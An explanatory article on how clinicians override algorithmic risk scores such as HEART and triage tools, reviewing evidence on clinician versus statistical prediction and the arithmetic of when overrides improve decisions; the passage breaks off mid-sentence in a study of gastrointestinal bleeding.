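# Clinician Overrides of Algorithmic Risk Scores and How Incentives Affect Them

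## What is a clinical risk score, and what counts as overriding it?

A clinical risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely a patient is to have a given outcome, such as a heart attack in the coming month. A fixed rule or a statistical model computes it from facts about the patient. Hospitals use such scores to help decide whom to admit, treat first or send home, but usually leave doctors and nurses free to decide otherwise. An override is a decision, made by someone who has seen the score, that differs from what the score or its recommendation indicates. Clinicians sometimes catch a danger that the score leaves out by overriding it, but they also sometimes discard an estimate that was better than their own.

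### A chest-pain patient with a low score

Suppose a 54-year-old woman who smokes and has high blood pressure comes to an emergency department with chest pain. Her account of the pain makes the doctor moderately suspicious of a heart problem. Her electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, is normal, and so is her level of troponin, a protein that leaks into the blood from damaged heart muscle. The doctor calculates her HEART score, which gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of five items: History, Electrocardiogram, Age, Risk factors and Troponin. *A prospective validation of the HEART score for chest pain patients* (Backus, Six and colleagues, 2013) gives the points as follows.

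| Item | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | Slightly or not suspicious | Moderately suspicious | Highly suspicious |
| ECG | Normal | Nonspecific changes | Significant ST depression, a sign of poor blood supply to the heart |
| Age | 45 or under | Over 45 and under 65 | 65 or over |
| Risk factors | None known | One or two | Three or more, or known artery disease |
| Troponin | Within the normal limit | One to three times the limit | Three times the limit or more |

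WikEM's *Template:HEART Score* lists the risk factors as high blood pressure, high cholesterol, diabetes, obesity, smoking and a family history of cardiovascular disease. The woman has two of these, which gives her one point. She gets another point for her history and one for her age, for a total of 3. Scores of 0 to 3 are low, 4 to 6 intermediate and 7 to 10 high. For low scores, Backus and colleagues favour skipping further tests and moving towards a quick discharge.

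The doctor admits her anyway because her pain came back while she was waiting and no clinic can see her this week. *Hospital Admission Despite Low-Risk History, Electrocardiogram, Age, Risk factors, and Troponin (HEART)* (Wang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) lists recurring symptoms and doubtful follow-up among the possible reasons for such admissions. Admitting her is an upward override, because the doctor treats her as higher risk than the score indicates. Sending home a patient with a score of 8 would be a downward override.

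The doctors who devised HEART chose its items and points from clinical experience and the medical literature, without fitting them to a database. They wanted a score as easy to use as the Apgar score for newborns. Evidence that it works had to come from validation, which means measuring a score's accuracy on patients other than those used to build it. Backus and colleagues followed 2,388 patients from ten Dutch hospitals for major adverse cardiac events within six weeks. These were heart attacks, procedures to open or bypass a coronary artery, treatable narrowings that doctors chose to manage without a procedure, and deaths from any cause. They occurred in 1.7% of patients with low scores, 16.6% with intermediate scores and 50.1% with high scores.

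One of the five items, the patient's history, is itself a judgment. If the doctor had called the woman's history highly suspicious, her score would have been 4. Admitting her would then have been consistent with the score, and nobody reviewing the records would have found an override. Wang and colleagues used the scores entered by the treating clinicians and did not recheck them, so their count of overrides leaves out any disagreement already reflected in the score.

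### From a score to a recommendation

Turning a total of 3 into advice requires a threshold, the score at which the recommended action changes. The usual HEART threshold is 4, but the choice depends on how much risk people will accept. Backus and colleagues counted a group as low risk if fewer than 5% of its members had an event. The American College of Cardiology's *2021 AHA/ACC Chest Pain Guideline Perspectives* (2021) gives a much stricter limit, a risk of death or a major cardiac event under 1% within 30 days. The Dutch low-score group, at 1.7% over six weeks, would probably have exceeded that limit. A later protocol, the HEART Pathway, adds repeat troponin tests to the score. In *Elevated Major Adverse Cardiac Event (MACE) Risk With a HEART Score*, Janese, Byun-Andersen and colleagues (2025) questioned whether a score of exactly 3, like the woman's, belongs in the low-risk group.

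The advice for the low-risk category is also mild. According to the guideline text reproduced in Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)*, it is "reasonable" to send low-risk patients home without admission or urgent cardiac testing. A doctor who keeps such a patient in the hospital is going against a recommendation but isn't breaking a rule.

Any admission threshold implies a view of how much worse a wrong discharge is than a needless admission. Let *p* be the patient's risk, *H* the extra harm of sending home someone who goes on to have an event, and *C* the burden of admitting someone who does not. Admission is the better choice on average when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, so the break-even risk is *C* / (*C* + *H*). A 5% threshold therefore suits someone who thinks a wrong discharge is 19 times as bad as a needless admission, and a 1% threshold suits someone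 who thinks it is 99 times as bad.

Four measures describe how accurate a score is, and the counts that Backus and colleagues report can illustrate most of them.

- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the score flags. With the threshold at 4, HEART flagged 392 of the 407 patients who had an event, or 96%.
- Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the score leaves unflagged: 855 of 1,981, or 43%.
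- Calibration is the match between predicted and observed risk. If a model gives 1,000 patients a risk of 2% each, about 20 of them should have the outcome.
- The area under the curve is the chance that a random patient with the outcome has a higher score than a random patient without it, with ties counting as half. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. HEART got 0.83, so it would rank about 83 of 100 such pairs correctly.

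Raising a risk score's threshold increases specificity but lowers sensitivity. Moving the threshold from 4 to 7 would have cut the number of flagged Dutch patients from 1,518 to 417, but raised the number of missed events from 15 to 198, for a sensitivity of 51% and a specificity of 90%.

Calibration can fail while the ranking stays good, because halving every predicted risk leaves the order of patients unchanged. Calibration also changes with time and place. Of the 33,392 low-scoring patients Wang and colleagues studied in six American emergency departments between 2021 and 2023, 120 (0.36%) had an event within 30 days. A doctor there who quoted the Dutch figure of 1.7% would have overstated the risk almost fivefold. Part of that gap comes from the American study's shorter follow-up and narrower list of events, and newer, more sensitive troponin tests may account for some of the rest.

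The Dutch accuracy figures also describe HEART under study conditions. Residents filled in a form, cardiologists classified the ECGs afterwards and a computer added up the points. A doctor who scores a patient during a busy shift may do less well.

### Triage levels, and tools that learn from past patients

Before a doctor calculates a HEART score, a nurse has usually assigned the patient a triage level, an urgency category used to decide who is seen first. The most common triage scale in the United States is the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) report in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* that over 70% of American emergency departments use it, while the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) gives a figure of 94%.

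The nurse works through four steps in order. A patient who needs an immediate lifesaving intervention is level 1. A patient who is in a high-risk situation, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress is level 2. For everyone else, the nurse predicts how many types of resource the patient will need before a doctor can decide where the patient goes next. Two or more means level 3, one means level 4 and none means level 5. Two blood tests count as one resource, while a blood test and a chest X-ray count as two. Finally, the nurse checks the vital signs. An adult with a heart rate above 100, a breathing rate above 20 or an oxygen saturation below 92% may move up to level 2.

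The handbook gives active chest pain that suggests a coronary cause as an example of level 2. The woman with a HEART score of 3 could therefore have been a level 2 patient an hour earlier. The two results would not conflict, because triage is for deciding how soon someone must see her, while HEART helps clinicians decide whether she can go home.

The Emergency Severity Index is a borderline risk score. Its steps are fixed, but apart from the vital signs, the answers come from the nurse's judgment, and the nurse has no separately computed level to reject. The nurse can still amend the level before a doctor or other provider evaluates the patient. The Emergency Nurses Association asks nurses who do so to document the change in the patient's condition, the reason for the new level and what they did in response.

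Machine-learning triage tools produce a separate level. Their developers fit a model to the records of past visits, which sets the weight given to each piece of information. For example, in *Emergency department triage prediction of clinical outcomes using machine learning models*, Raita, Goto and colleagues (2019) built four models from a random 70% of the adult visits in a national survey. Johns Hopkins has used such a tool in place of the Emergency Severity Index since 2017, according to Hinson (2023), who works there.

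*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes how one of these tools works. Levin is employed by the diagnostics company Danaher. The tool uses the patient's age, sex, means of arrival, vital signs, main complaint and current medical problems to estimate three probabilities: that the patient will die in hospital or need intensive care, will need emergency surgery, or will be admitted. If the probability of intensive care or surgery passes a set threshold, the tool recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise it uses the probability of admission to choose between levels 3, 4 and 5. Within seconds the nurse sees the recommended level with a short written explanation, and may then assign a different level.

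A clinician can check a HEART score mentally and see that one more point would change the category, but can't recompute a machine-learning estimate and has to rely on the software's explanation. However, overrides of the software are easier to count because it produces its recommendation without anyone adding up points.

### Four behaviours that go by one name

Researchers use "override" for at least four kinds of behaviour. The simplest is changing a risk category, as when a nurse sees a recommended level 3 and records a 2. Both ratings are on the same scale, so researchers can measure the direction and size of the disagreement.

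A clinician who rejects a recommendation leaves the score unchanged but acts against it. Wang and colleagues define an override as admitting a patient despite a HEART score below 4, and they found that doctors overrode 6.3% of low scores. This definition covers only upward overrides. It can also include cases where the doctor agreed with the score about the patient's heart but admitted the patient for another reason. Wang and colleagues excluded patients with diagnoses such as pneumonia or a rib fracture, but the records did not always show why a doctor admitted a patient.

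Clinicians can also dismiss alerts from clinical decision support, the general name for software that gives them patient-specific alerts, scores or recommendations. A doctor who closes a pop-up warning about sepsis may think the warning is wrong, or may have already ordered antibiotics. Studies of dismissals also tend to count alerts rather than patients, and one patient can set off many alerts.

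Clinicians who never consult the tool are not overriding it by the definition at the start of this section, because they have no estimate to depart from. At the hospitals in Wang and colleagues' study, clinicians could choose whether to complete the HEART score. Of 138,956 chest-pain visits with a troponin test, only 57,906 had a documented score and also passed the study's screening by diagnosis. Clinicians who skip the score may distrust it, be in a hurry or find the case obvious.

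The override rate can differ several-fold depending on how an override is defined. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients with chest pain, doctors complete the score for 60. Of those 60 patients, 40 score low, and doctors admit 4 of the 40 but follow the score in every other case. The override rate is then 10% of low scores, or about 7% of all scores. If the 40 patients without a score also count as overrides, the rate is 44% of all patients.

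*Adherence to Accelerated Diagnostic Protocol for Chest Pain in Five Emergency Departments* uses an even broader term, "non-adherence". This can include taking a blood sample at the wrong time or failing to order a repeat test, and neither has to involve disagreement about risk.

A doctor whose decision differs from a score the doctor never saw is not engaging in any of these four behaviours. In *Validation of the HEART score in Indian population*, emergency physicians at a hospital in Chennai treated 87 patients by their own judgment while the researchers calculated HEART scores separately. If a physician admitted a patient with a score of 2, that was not an override, because the physician had not seen the score. In the largest study of American triage, Sax and colleagues compared the levels that nurses had assigned in 5.3 million visits with levels computed later from the care each patient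 turned out to need, and judged about a third of the assignments wrong. Those were not overrides either, because the computed levels did not exist when the nurses made their decisions. Comparisons of this kind can show whether clinicians or rules predict better, but not what clinicians do with a score once they have it, or whether a reward or a threat would change that.

### What counts as an incentive

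An incentive is anything that makes a choice better or worse for the clinician who makes it, such as pay, standing with colleagues, legal exposure or discipline by an employer. The Emergency Nurses Association describes colleagues who press triage nurses to lower a patient's triage level because the department is crowded, and it warns against using levels to manipulate measures such as the time from arrival to ECG. *Comparison of usual care and the HEART score* links the mistaken discharge of heart patients to deaths and legal liability.

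What an incentive rewards matters as much as its size. The hospitals in Wang and colleagues' study tracked completion of the first four HEART items as a quality measure, which gave doctors a reason to fill in the score but no particular reason to follow it. A bonus for correct predictions would reward doctors for accuracy, whether they followed the score or overrode it. A penalty for departing from a protocol would give them a reason to follow the score even when it is wrong.

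Motives are harder to classify. *The impact of the HEART risk score in the early assessment* attributes many hospital stays for chest pain to doctors' fear of missing a heart condition. This fear is ordinary clinical concern to the extent that doctors are worried about the patient, but it is an incentive to the extent that they are worried about a complaint or a lawsuit.

Incentives can produce an override even when doctor and score agree on the risk. Suppose both put the woman's risk at 1%, and that for her a wrong discharge would be 49 times as bad as a needless admission. Her break-even risk is 2%, so she should go home. But the doctor would face the lawsuit and does not pay for the bed. If that makes a wrong discharge 199 times as bad as a needless admission for the doctor, the doctor's break-even risk is 0.5%, so the doctor admits her.

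## Who predicts better, clinicians or statistical rules?

When a doctor overrides a score because they disagree about the risk, the patient benefits only if the doctor's estimate is more accurate. Psychologists have compared people's predictions with those of formulas since at least the 1950s, and the formulas have usually been as accurate or more accurate. However, emergency physicians have predicted about as well as the decision aids in their field, and whether the doctor or the formula predicts better also varies considerably among doctors.

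### Meehl's book and the studies that followed

In a typical comparison, clinicians and a decision rule predict the same outcome for the same people, and researchers check both sets of predictions against what happened. The rule's prediction is mechanical because a fixed formula combines the information, while the clinician's is holistic because the clinician combines it mentally. Either kind of prediction can use information that comes from a person. For example, a formula can include a nurse's rating of how ill a patient looks.

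The American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the early comparisons in a 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He found about 20 studies, and in every one the formula predicted at least as well as the clinicians. Clinical psychologists had expected formulas to set a minimum that experienced clinicians would easily exceed. The psychologist Robyn Dawes wrote in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972) that the formulas' accuracy had turned out to be an upper limit instead.

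Later reviews covered far more studies. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, reviewed 136 and concluded that mechanical prediction was almost always as accurate as clinicians or more so. The best-known meta-analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled studies of human health and behavior and found mechanical predictions about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, rules did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies. In the rest, clinicians did about as well or better, and most of those results were presumably near ties, since Grove and Meehl seldom found clinicians ahead. Statistical methods were also somewhat more accurate than mental-health practitioners across 67 studies from 56 years of research, by 13%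 in the most stringent set of comparisons.

An advantage of 10% is modest, and an average over so many tasks says little about one score in one hospital.

### Models with random weights

Most of the winning formulas were linear models, which multiply each piece of information by a weight and add up the results. In a proper linear model, a statistician picks the weights that best predicted the outcome in past cases. In an improper one, the weights come from somewhere else, such as intuition or a decision to count everything equally. Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that even improper models tend to predict better than people.

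The argument grew out of the odd finding that formulas fitted to experts' own past predictions, without using the outcomes, predicted better than the experts. This happened with 26 of 29 clinical psychologists who tried to tell neurotic from psychotic patients by their personality-test profiles. Dawes first thought such a formula applied the expert's knowledge without the expert's lapses. To check this, an assistant built 10,000 models for each task with random weights, fixing only the direction of each weight in advance so that, for example, a higher test score always counted in a student's favor.

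The random models predicted about as well as the models of the experts, and sometimes much better. The table gives the average correlation between prediction and outcome, where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect. The fitted weights come from proper models that the researchers tested on new cases.

| Task | People | Model of the person | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
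| Psychologists predict neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students predict other students' grades | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Oregon students predict the same grades | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Admissions committee predicts later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Only the top row includes clinicians, and random weights beat them only slightly, by 0.30 to 0.28. The committee's 0.19 is based on only 23 students. The older claim that fitted weights predict better than clinicians is better supported, since none of the 29 psychologists beat the proper model, although five did beat equal weights.

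Weights matter less than one might expect because different weighted sums of the same facts tend to agree. Suppose one formula counts the first of two facts double and another counts the second double. Their results correlate at 0.80 even if the facts are uncorrelated, and more strongly if the facts tend to occur together. This helps explain why the HEART score works even though it is an improper linear model, meaning that its designers did not fit the points to data.

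Dawes thought prediction still needs experts to choose which facts to collect and to judge whether each one makes an outcome more or less likely. Experts are good at this but worse at combining the facts into an overall prediction. In a 1972 study by Einhorn that Dawes describes, expert doctors scored features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings had practically no correlation with how long the patients lived, but the same doctors' feature scores did predict survival when a regression combined them.

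### Why rules tend to win

A statistical rule always makes the same prediction from the same facts, but a person's prediction shifts with fatigue, headaches, boredom and whether the last few cases were strong or weak (examples from Dawes).

Inconsistency lowers accuracy even when the person's knowledge is perfect. Suppose a doctor rates risk from 0 to 10. By the doctor's own standards, patient A deserves a 6 and patient B a 4, and A really is at higher risk. But the day's distractions independently raise each rating by two points, lower it by two points or leave it unchanged, with equal chance. Of the nine equally likely combinations, A gets the higher rating in six, the two tie in two, and B gets the higher rating in one. If a tie counts as half, the doctor ranks the pair correctly 78% of the time, while a rule that applied the same standards consistently would always rank them correctly.

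There is a general version of this. If the lapses have nothing to do with the patient, the accuracy of a person's predictions is

*accuracy of the person* = *accuracy of the person's underlying policy* × *consistency*,

where all three are correlations and consistency is the correlation between what the person predicts and what the policy implies. A policy that would correlate with the outcome at 0.50 gives only 0.40 in the hands of someone whose consistency is 0.80.

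Applied to the table, the formula suggests that consistency was about 0.66 for the Illinois students (0.33 divided by 0.50) and about 0.90 for the psychologists. Inconsistency can therefore explain most of the students' shortfall against fitted weights but little of the psychologists'. Removing the psychologists' inconsistency raises their accuracy from 0.28 to 0.31, and better weights account for the remaining rise to 0.46. This assumes that the model of each person captures everything valid in that person's thinking, which may not be true for some of them.

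People weight facts poorly partly because vivid cases sway them. One memorable patient whose outcome contradicted the statistics can influence a clinician more than data on several hundred whose outcomes did not. A fitted model weights a fact only to the extent that it correlated with the outcome in past patients. Fitting is unreliable when there are few past patients, which is why equal weights beat fitted ones in three rows of the table. Dawes says fitting requires 15 or 20 cases for each piece of information.

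Experience does not reliably correct the weights either, because people's decisions affect the outcomes they would have to learn from. In Dawes's example, a waiter who expects a bad tip from certain customers neglects them and gets a bad tip. Similarly, a doctor who admits a low-risk patient may credit the admission when the patient recovers.

A statistical rule still cannot use information that its designers left out. The usual example is a broken-leg case, in which a rare fact outside the formula determines the outcome.

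### Emergency physicians against their decision aids

That gap raises a serious objection to the older literature. In the studies known to Dawes in 1972, the clinician and the formula worked from the same coded facts, so the comparison left out whatever a clinician might notice in person. Grove and Meehl partly answered this objection, since the clinicians in their studies always had the equation's data and sometimes had more. Still, a psychologist reading a test profile can observe much less than a doctor examining someone with chest pain.

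When researchers test doctors at the bedside, the rules lose most of their advantage. *Structured Clinical Decision Aids Are Seldom Compared With Subjective Physician Judgment* (Schriger, Elder and Cooper, 2017) reviewed 18 years of research articles in *Annals of Emergency Medicine* and found 171 studies of decision aids, ranging from single blood tests to formal scoring systems. Of the 131 studies that followed patients forward in time, only 15 compared the aid with a physician's unaided judgment. The review added six comparisons from other publications, and the aid was superior in two of the 21.

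*A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) covered more than one journal and included only validated rules. It included 31 studies with 46 comparisons, for conditions such as blood clots, fractures and appendicitis. In 36 comparisons, rule and clinician missed about the same proportion of diagnoses, and in nine of these the rule gave fewer false alarms. The rule missed more diagnoses in eight comparisons. It missed fewer in the other two, but gave more false alarms in both.

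Much of the disagreement between doctors and rules in these studies came from how cautiously each classified patients rather than how well each distinguished the sick from the healthy. Two of the larger studies that Sanders and colleagues tabulate dealt with pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Kabrhel and colleagues, with 7,940 patients, found that doctors' estimates performed about as well as the Wells score, a common rule for this condition. The doctors' estimates had a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 70%, compared with 68% and 72% for the Wells score. Kline and colleagues, with 8,138 patients, compared doctors' estimates with PERC, a checklist that clears a patient only when no warning sign is present. PERC had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 25%, compared with 71% and 69% for the doctors' estimates.

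By those percentages, PERC would have caught about 140 more clots than the doctors but raised about 3,300 more false alarms, or about 24 for every extra clot. Someone who thinks a missed clot is more than 24 times as bad as a needless work-up should prefer PERC, and anyone else should prefer the doctors. This difference could arise even if PERC and the doctors were equally good at telling sick patients from healthy ones.

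Critics made a version of this point to Dawes in the 1970s, saying that correlations ignore how much worse some mistakes are than others. Dawes replied that admissions committees only need to rank applicants, and that the critics had never specified how serious each mistake was. This reply works for admissions, but less well for an emergency department, where the doctor has to decide whether to send each patient home regardless of who else is waiting.

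The emergency studies also have weaknesses. In 33 of the 46 comparisons, clinicians recorded structured data, often the rule's own items, around the time they gave their opinion. Filling in such a form may improve a doctor's judgment, so a doctor without one on a busy shift might do worse. On the other hand, Sanders and colleagues usually could not tell whether researchers who calculated a rule afterwards already knew the diagnoses. If they did, the rule would have looked more accurate than it was. The search for studies also ended in 2013, and only one of the 25 rules was a neural network. It is therefore reasonable to start by assuming that a doctor at the bedside and a simple published rule predict equally well, but this assumption doesn't extend to machine-learning tools.

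### Comparing doctors one at a time

An average can also hide large differences between doctors. *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms* (Feng, Hong and colleagues, 2024) compared individual doctors with a machine-learning model, using data from the free check-ups that China offers to couples planning a pregnancy. In these check-ups, doctors judge whether the pregnancy is at risk of a bad outcome. They made their diagnoses without the model, so they were not overriding it.

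The method compares doctors with the model's error curve. Each threshold gives the model a true positive rate (its sensitivity) and a false positive rate (the share of healthy pregnancies it wrongly flags), and the curve plots the first rate against the second for every threshold. A doctor's yes-or-no decisions give only one pair of rates, so the doctor appears as a single point on the same chart. If that point lies below the curve, some threshold would let the model catch more of the bad outcomes with no more false alarms.

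Feng and colleagues show why plotting the average doctor, as many earlier studies did, can mislead. For example, a cautious doctor might catch 90% of bad outcomes and wrongly flag 45% of healthy pregnancies, while a relaxed one catches 40% and wrongly flags 5%. If both lie on the model's curve, neither is worse than the model. Their average, 65% caught and 25% wrongly flagged, lies on the straight line between them, but the model's curve runs above that line. At 25% wrongly flagged the model might catch 78%, so the average doctor looks worse than the model even though neither real doctor is.

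The Chinese doctors did differ this much, with some flagging almost everyone and others almost no one. Among those with at least 300 diagnoses, the false positive rate averaged 24%, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. Some of the differences could be due to chance, because the median doctor had only about 400 diagnoses. Feng and colleagues therefore replaced a doctor only when the data gave strong evidence, at a 95% level, that the model was better.

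By that standard the model outperformed 46.1% of the doctors. The share was 51.2% among doctors who had worked only in township clinics and 39.8% among those who had worked only in county hospitals. When Feng and colleagues gave the replaced doctors' cases to the model and left the other doctors in place, the true positive rate rose by 46.6% and the false positive rate fell by 10.1% in a separate part of the data.

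This was a large gain for a mediocre model, whose area under the curve was only a little above 0.68. The other 53.9% of doctors weren't necessarily better than the model, since there may have been too little evidence to judge many of them. The method also assumes that each doctor applies one threshold to all patients, so a doctor who is deliberately more cautious with some couples than with others could look unskilled. If a doctor's warning led a couple to treatment that prevented the problem, the warning would count as a false alarm in the data.

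### Language models against physicians

The newest systems to be compared with clinicians are large language models, which can use a patient's notes as written, without anyone coding them first. They are not decision rules in the strict sense, because the same model can give different answers to the same question.

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested OpenAI's o1 on 76 real cases from the emergency department of a Boston teaching hospital. The model and two attending physicians (doctors who have completed their training) each listed likely diagnoses from the written record at three points in the patient's stay. Two other attending physicians graded the lists without being told whether a person or the model had written them, and could rarely tell. The table shows the share of cases in which a list contained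 the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

| Point in the stay | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Seen by the emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was widest at triage, when the least information was available, and there it beat the better physician by nine patients. Two physicians from one hospital are a small sample, and the graders gave the same score only 54% of the time. The physicians also worked from text alone, whereas seeing and hearing patients may have given physicians an advantage in the bedside studies. Brodeur and colleagues add that emergency decisions often depend on how urgent the case is and where the patient should go next, and that judging these is a different task from naming the disease.

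Another of their experiments tested a task closer to what a risk score does. They gave o1-preview, an early release of o1, five primary-care cases in which 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants had estimated the probability of a disease before and after a test result. The clinicians' estimates varied far more than the model's. In the case about reduced blood flow to the heart, the model's estimates after the test were also much closer to the reference values. Variation between clinicians differs from the inconsistency within one person in the earlier example, but it too can make a patient's estimate depend on chance, in this case on which clinician they see.

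The work first appeared as a preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), in December 2024. Newer models have long since replaced o1, and Brodeur and colleagues expected them to do as well or better, so the Boston figures probably understate what current models can do with written cases.

Hospitals mostly want to know how well doctors do when they can use such a model, and the evidence on this is mixed. Feng and colleagues cite five studies in which doctors improved markedly when they could consult an algorithm and two in which some doctors got worse. Brodeur and colleagues reproduce results from earlier experiments with GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. On six diagnostic cases, the median score was 92% for GPT-4 alone, 76% for physicians who could use it, and 74% for physicians with conventional resources. On five cases about treatment and next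 steps, the medians were 42%, 41% and 34%, in the same order.

There were too few cases for the exact figures to mean much, but on the diagnostic cases, a tool that scored 92% on its own raised the physicians' scores by only about two points. The physicians may have overridden good suggestions, or they may have asked the wrong questions and so never seen any good suggestions to override.

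## When does an override make a decision more accurate?

Doctors who are less accurate than an algorithm can still improve on it, as long as most of the recommendations they override are wrong. For a yes-or-no decision in which every mistake counts the same, more than half of the overridden recommendations must be wrong. This is hard to achieve with a good algorithm because few of its recommendations are wrong.

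### Counting right and wrong overrides

Suppose an algorithm recommends either admitting each patient or sending them home. Overriding reverses the recommendation, so it either corrects a mistake or creates one. Let *q* be the share of all cases that a clinician overrides, and *r* the share of those overridden cases in which the algorithm was right. The clinician then corrects a mistake in *q*(1 − *r*) of all cases and creates one in *qr*, which gives

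*change in accuracy* = *q*(1 − *r*) − *qr* = *q*(1 − 2*r*).

Overrides therefore raise accuracy only if *r* is below one half. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) base their analysis of AI-assisted decisions on the same balance of correct and wrong overrides.

For example, an algorithm might be right about 850 of 1,000 patients (85%), and a clinician might override 100 of its recommendations. If the algorithm was right about 70 of those 100 (*r* = 0.7), the clinician corrects 30 mistakes and creates 70, and accuracy falls to 81%. If it was right about only 40 (*r* = 0.4), the clinician corrects 60 and creates 40, and accuracy rises to 87%.

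The clinician who lowers accuracy to 81% has some skill at spotting errors. Of the recommendations this clinician overrides, 30% are wrong, compared with 15% of all recommendations. Overriding the same number at random would have lowered accuracy to 78%. The clinician can point to 30 patients who got a better decision because of an override, but the hospital would have made fewer mistakes by following the algorithm every time.

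Schoeffer and colleagues show that overriding an algorithm at more than twice its error rate always lowers accuracy. If 150 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, a clinician who overrides more than 300 must create more mistakes than they correct, even if they find all 150 errors.

Very different behavior can produce the same accuracy. If an algorithm is right 70% of the time, a person who never overrides it will be right 70% of the time, and so will a person who overrides it in 60% of cases and is right in half of those overrides. An experiment that reports only final accuracy could therefore miss a large effect of an incentive on overrides.

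### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

The formula treats a needless admission and a missed heart attack as equally bad. If one is worse, an upward override reduces expected harm when the patient's true risk, given everything the doctor can find out at the time, exceeds the break-even risk for admission, C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN), where C_FP is the harm from a needless admission and C_FN is the harm from a missed heart attack.

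If a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, an upward override breaks even when the patient's risk is 1/21, or about 4.8%. At that risk, 20 of every 21 upward overrides are unnecessary, but the harm prevented by the other one equals the harm done by those 20.

Upward overrides can therefore be justified even when most of them look wrong. Suppose catching one patient who needs admission is worth 20 false alarms. A doctor who admits 100 low-scoring patients with a true risk of 10% catches ten who needed it, which is worth 200 false alarms and justifies the 90 that occurred. If another doctor's 100 patients have a true risk of 1%, the one catch doesn't justify the 99 false alarms. It takes many cases to tell the two doctors apart, because after ten overrides the first still has about a one-in-three chance of having caught nobody.

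Downward overrides must meet a much stricter standard. With the same costs, sending a patient home against the score is justified only if the patient's risk of an event is below 4.8%. In the earlier formula, this means *r* must stay below 0.05 for downward overrides, although it can be as high as 0.95 for upward ones.

This can reverse the verdict on the clinician with an *r* of 0.7. If all 100 overrides were upward, they caught 30 patients at the price of 70 false alarms. Accuracy fell by four points, but the catches were worth 600 false alarms. Researchers often report such trade-offs as net benefit, which *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* defines as

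*net benefit* = *TP*/*n* − (*FP*/*n*) × *p*/(1 − *p*),

where *TP* is the number of patients correctly flagged, *FP* the number of false alarms, *n* the number of patients and *p* the threshold risk. Here the overrides raise it by 0.030 − 0.070 × 1/20, or 0.0265. That is as good as catching 26 or 27 more patients per 1,000 without a single extra false alarm.

These verdicts depend on how much worse a missed case is assumed to be than a false positive. For suspected acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or a related sudden loss of blood flow to the heart), Kline, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in *Pretest probability assessment derived from attribute matching*, weighed the risks of false-positive tests against those of untreated disease and arrived at a threshold of 2%, which treats a missed case as 49 times as bad as a false positive. Admitting a patient with a 3% risk would be right by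 that threshold but wrong by the 4.8% one. *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice* argues that science cannot settle how many referrals are justified to avoid one missed case, and that people outside medicine should take part in the discussion.

### Broken-leg cases

A doctor who overrides a score needs a reason to think that this patient's risk differs from the score's estimate. Recht (2025) retells Meehl's example of a good reason in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*. An actuarial table gives Professor Glotz a 90% chance of going to the movies on any Friday, but this Friday the professor has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should put the chance near zero.

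Meehl accepted that clinicians might notice such things, but replied that researchers could still check the clinicians' guesses against what happened, as they would a formula's. Recht argues that this way of scoring predictions almost guarantees that the rule will do better. If people have the same recorded facts, the best prediction for all of them depends only on how often the outcome occurred among similar people in the past. For 100 professors like Glotz, predicting a trip to the movies every time would be right 90 times. A clinician who picks out ten of them as likely to stay home, knowing nothing more about them, will on average pick nine moviegoers and be right only 82 times. If the clinician can see which ten have broken legs, all 100 predictions will be right.

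The clinician must therefore have information that the score lacks. This information need not be as dramatic as a broken leg, because simple scores discard a lot of detail. HEART gives one point for age whether the patient is 46 or 64, and one point for troponin whether the level is barely above the limit or nearly three times as high. Recht's argument applies to the best possible rule for the recorded facts, and a score with three levels per item is probably not that rule.

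The clinician must also weigh the information correctly. Suppose a score puts a patient's risk at 1%, the threshold for admission is 4.8%, and the clinician notices something the score left out that raises the true risk to 2%. If the clinician reacts as though the risk were 20% and admits the patient, the override is a mistake, because the true risk is still below the threshold.

In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) found that emergency physicians had useful information but did not make more accurate decisions overall than the Glasgow-Blatchford score. They studied 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals with bleeding in the digestive tract. The score combines nine facts about a patient, including blood pressure and hemoglobin, into a total from 0 to 23, and guidelines regard patients with 0 or 1 as safe to send home. The study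 defined a bad outcome as an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or a return to the hospital within 30 days of discharge.

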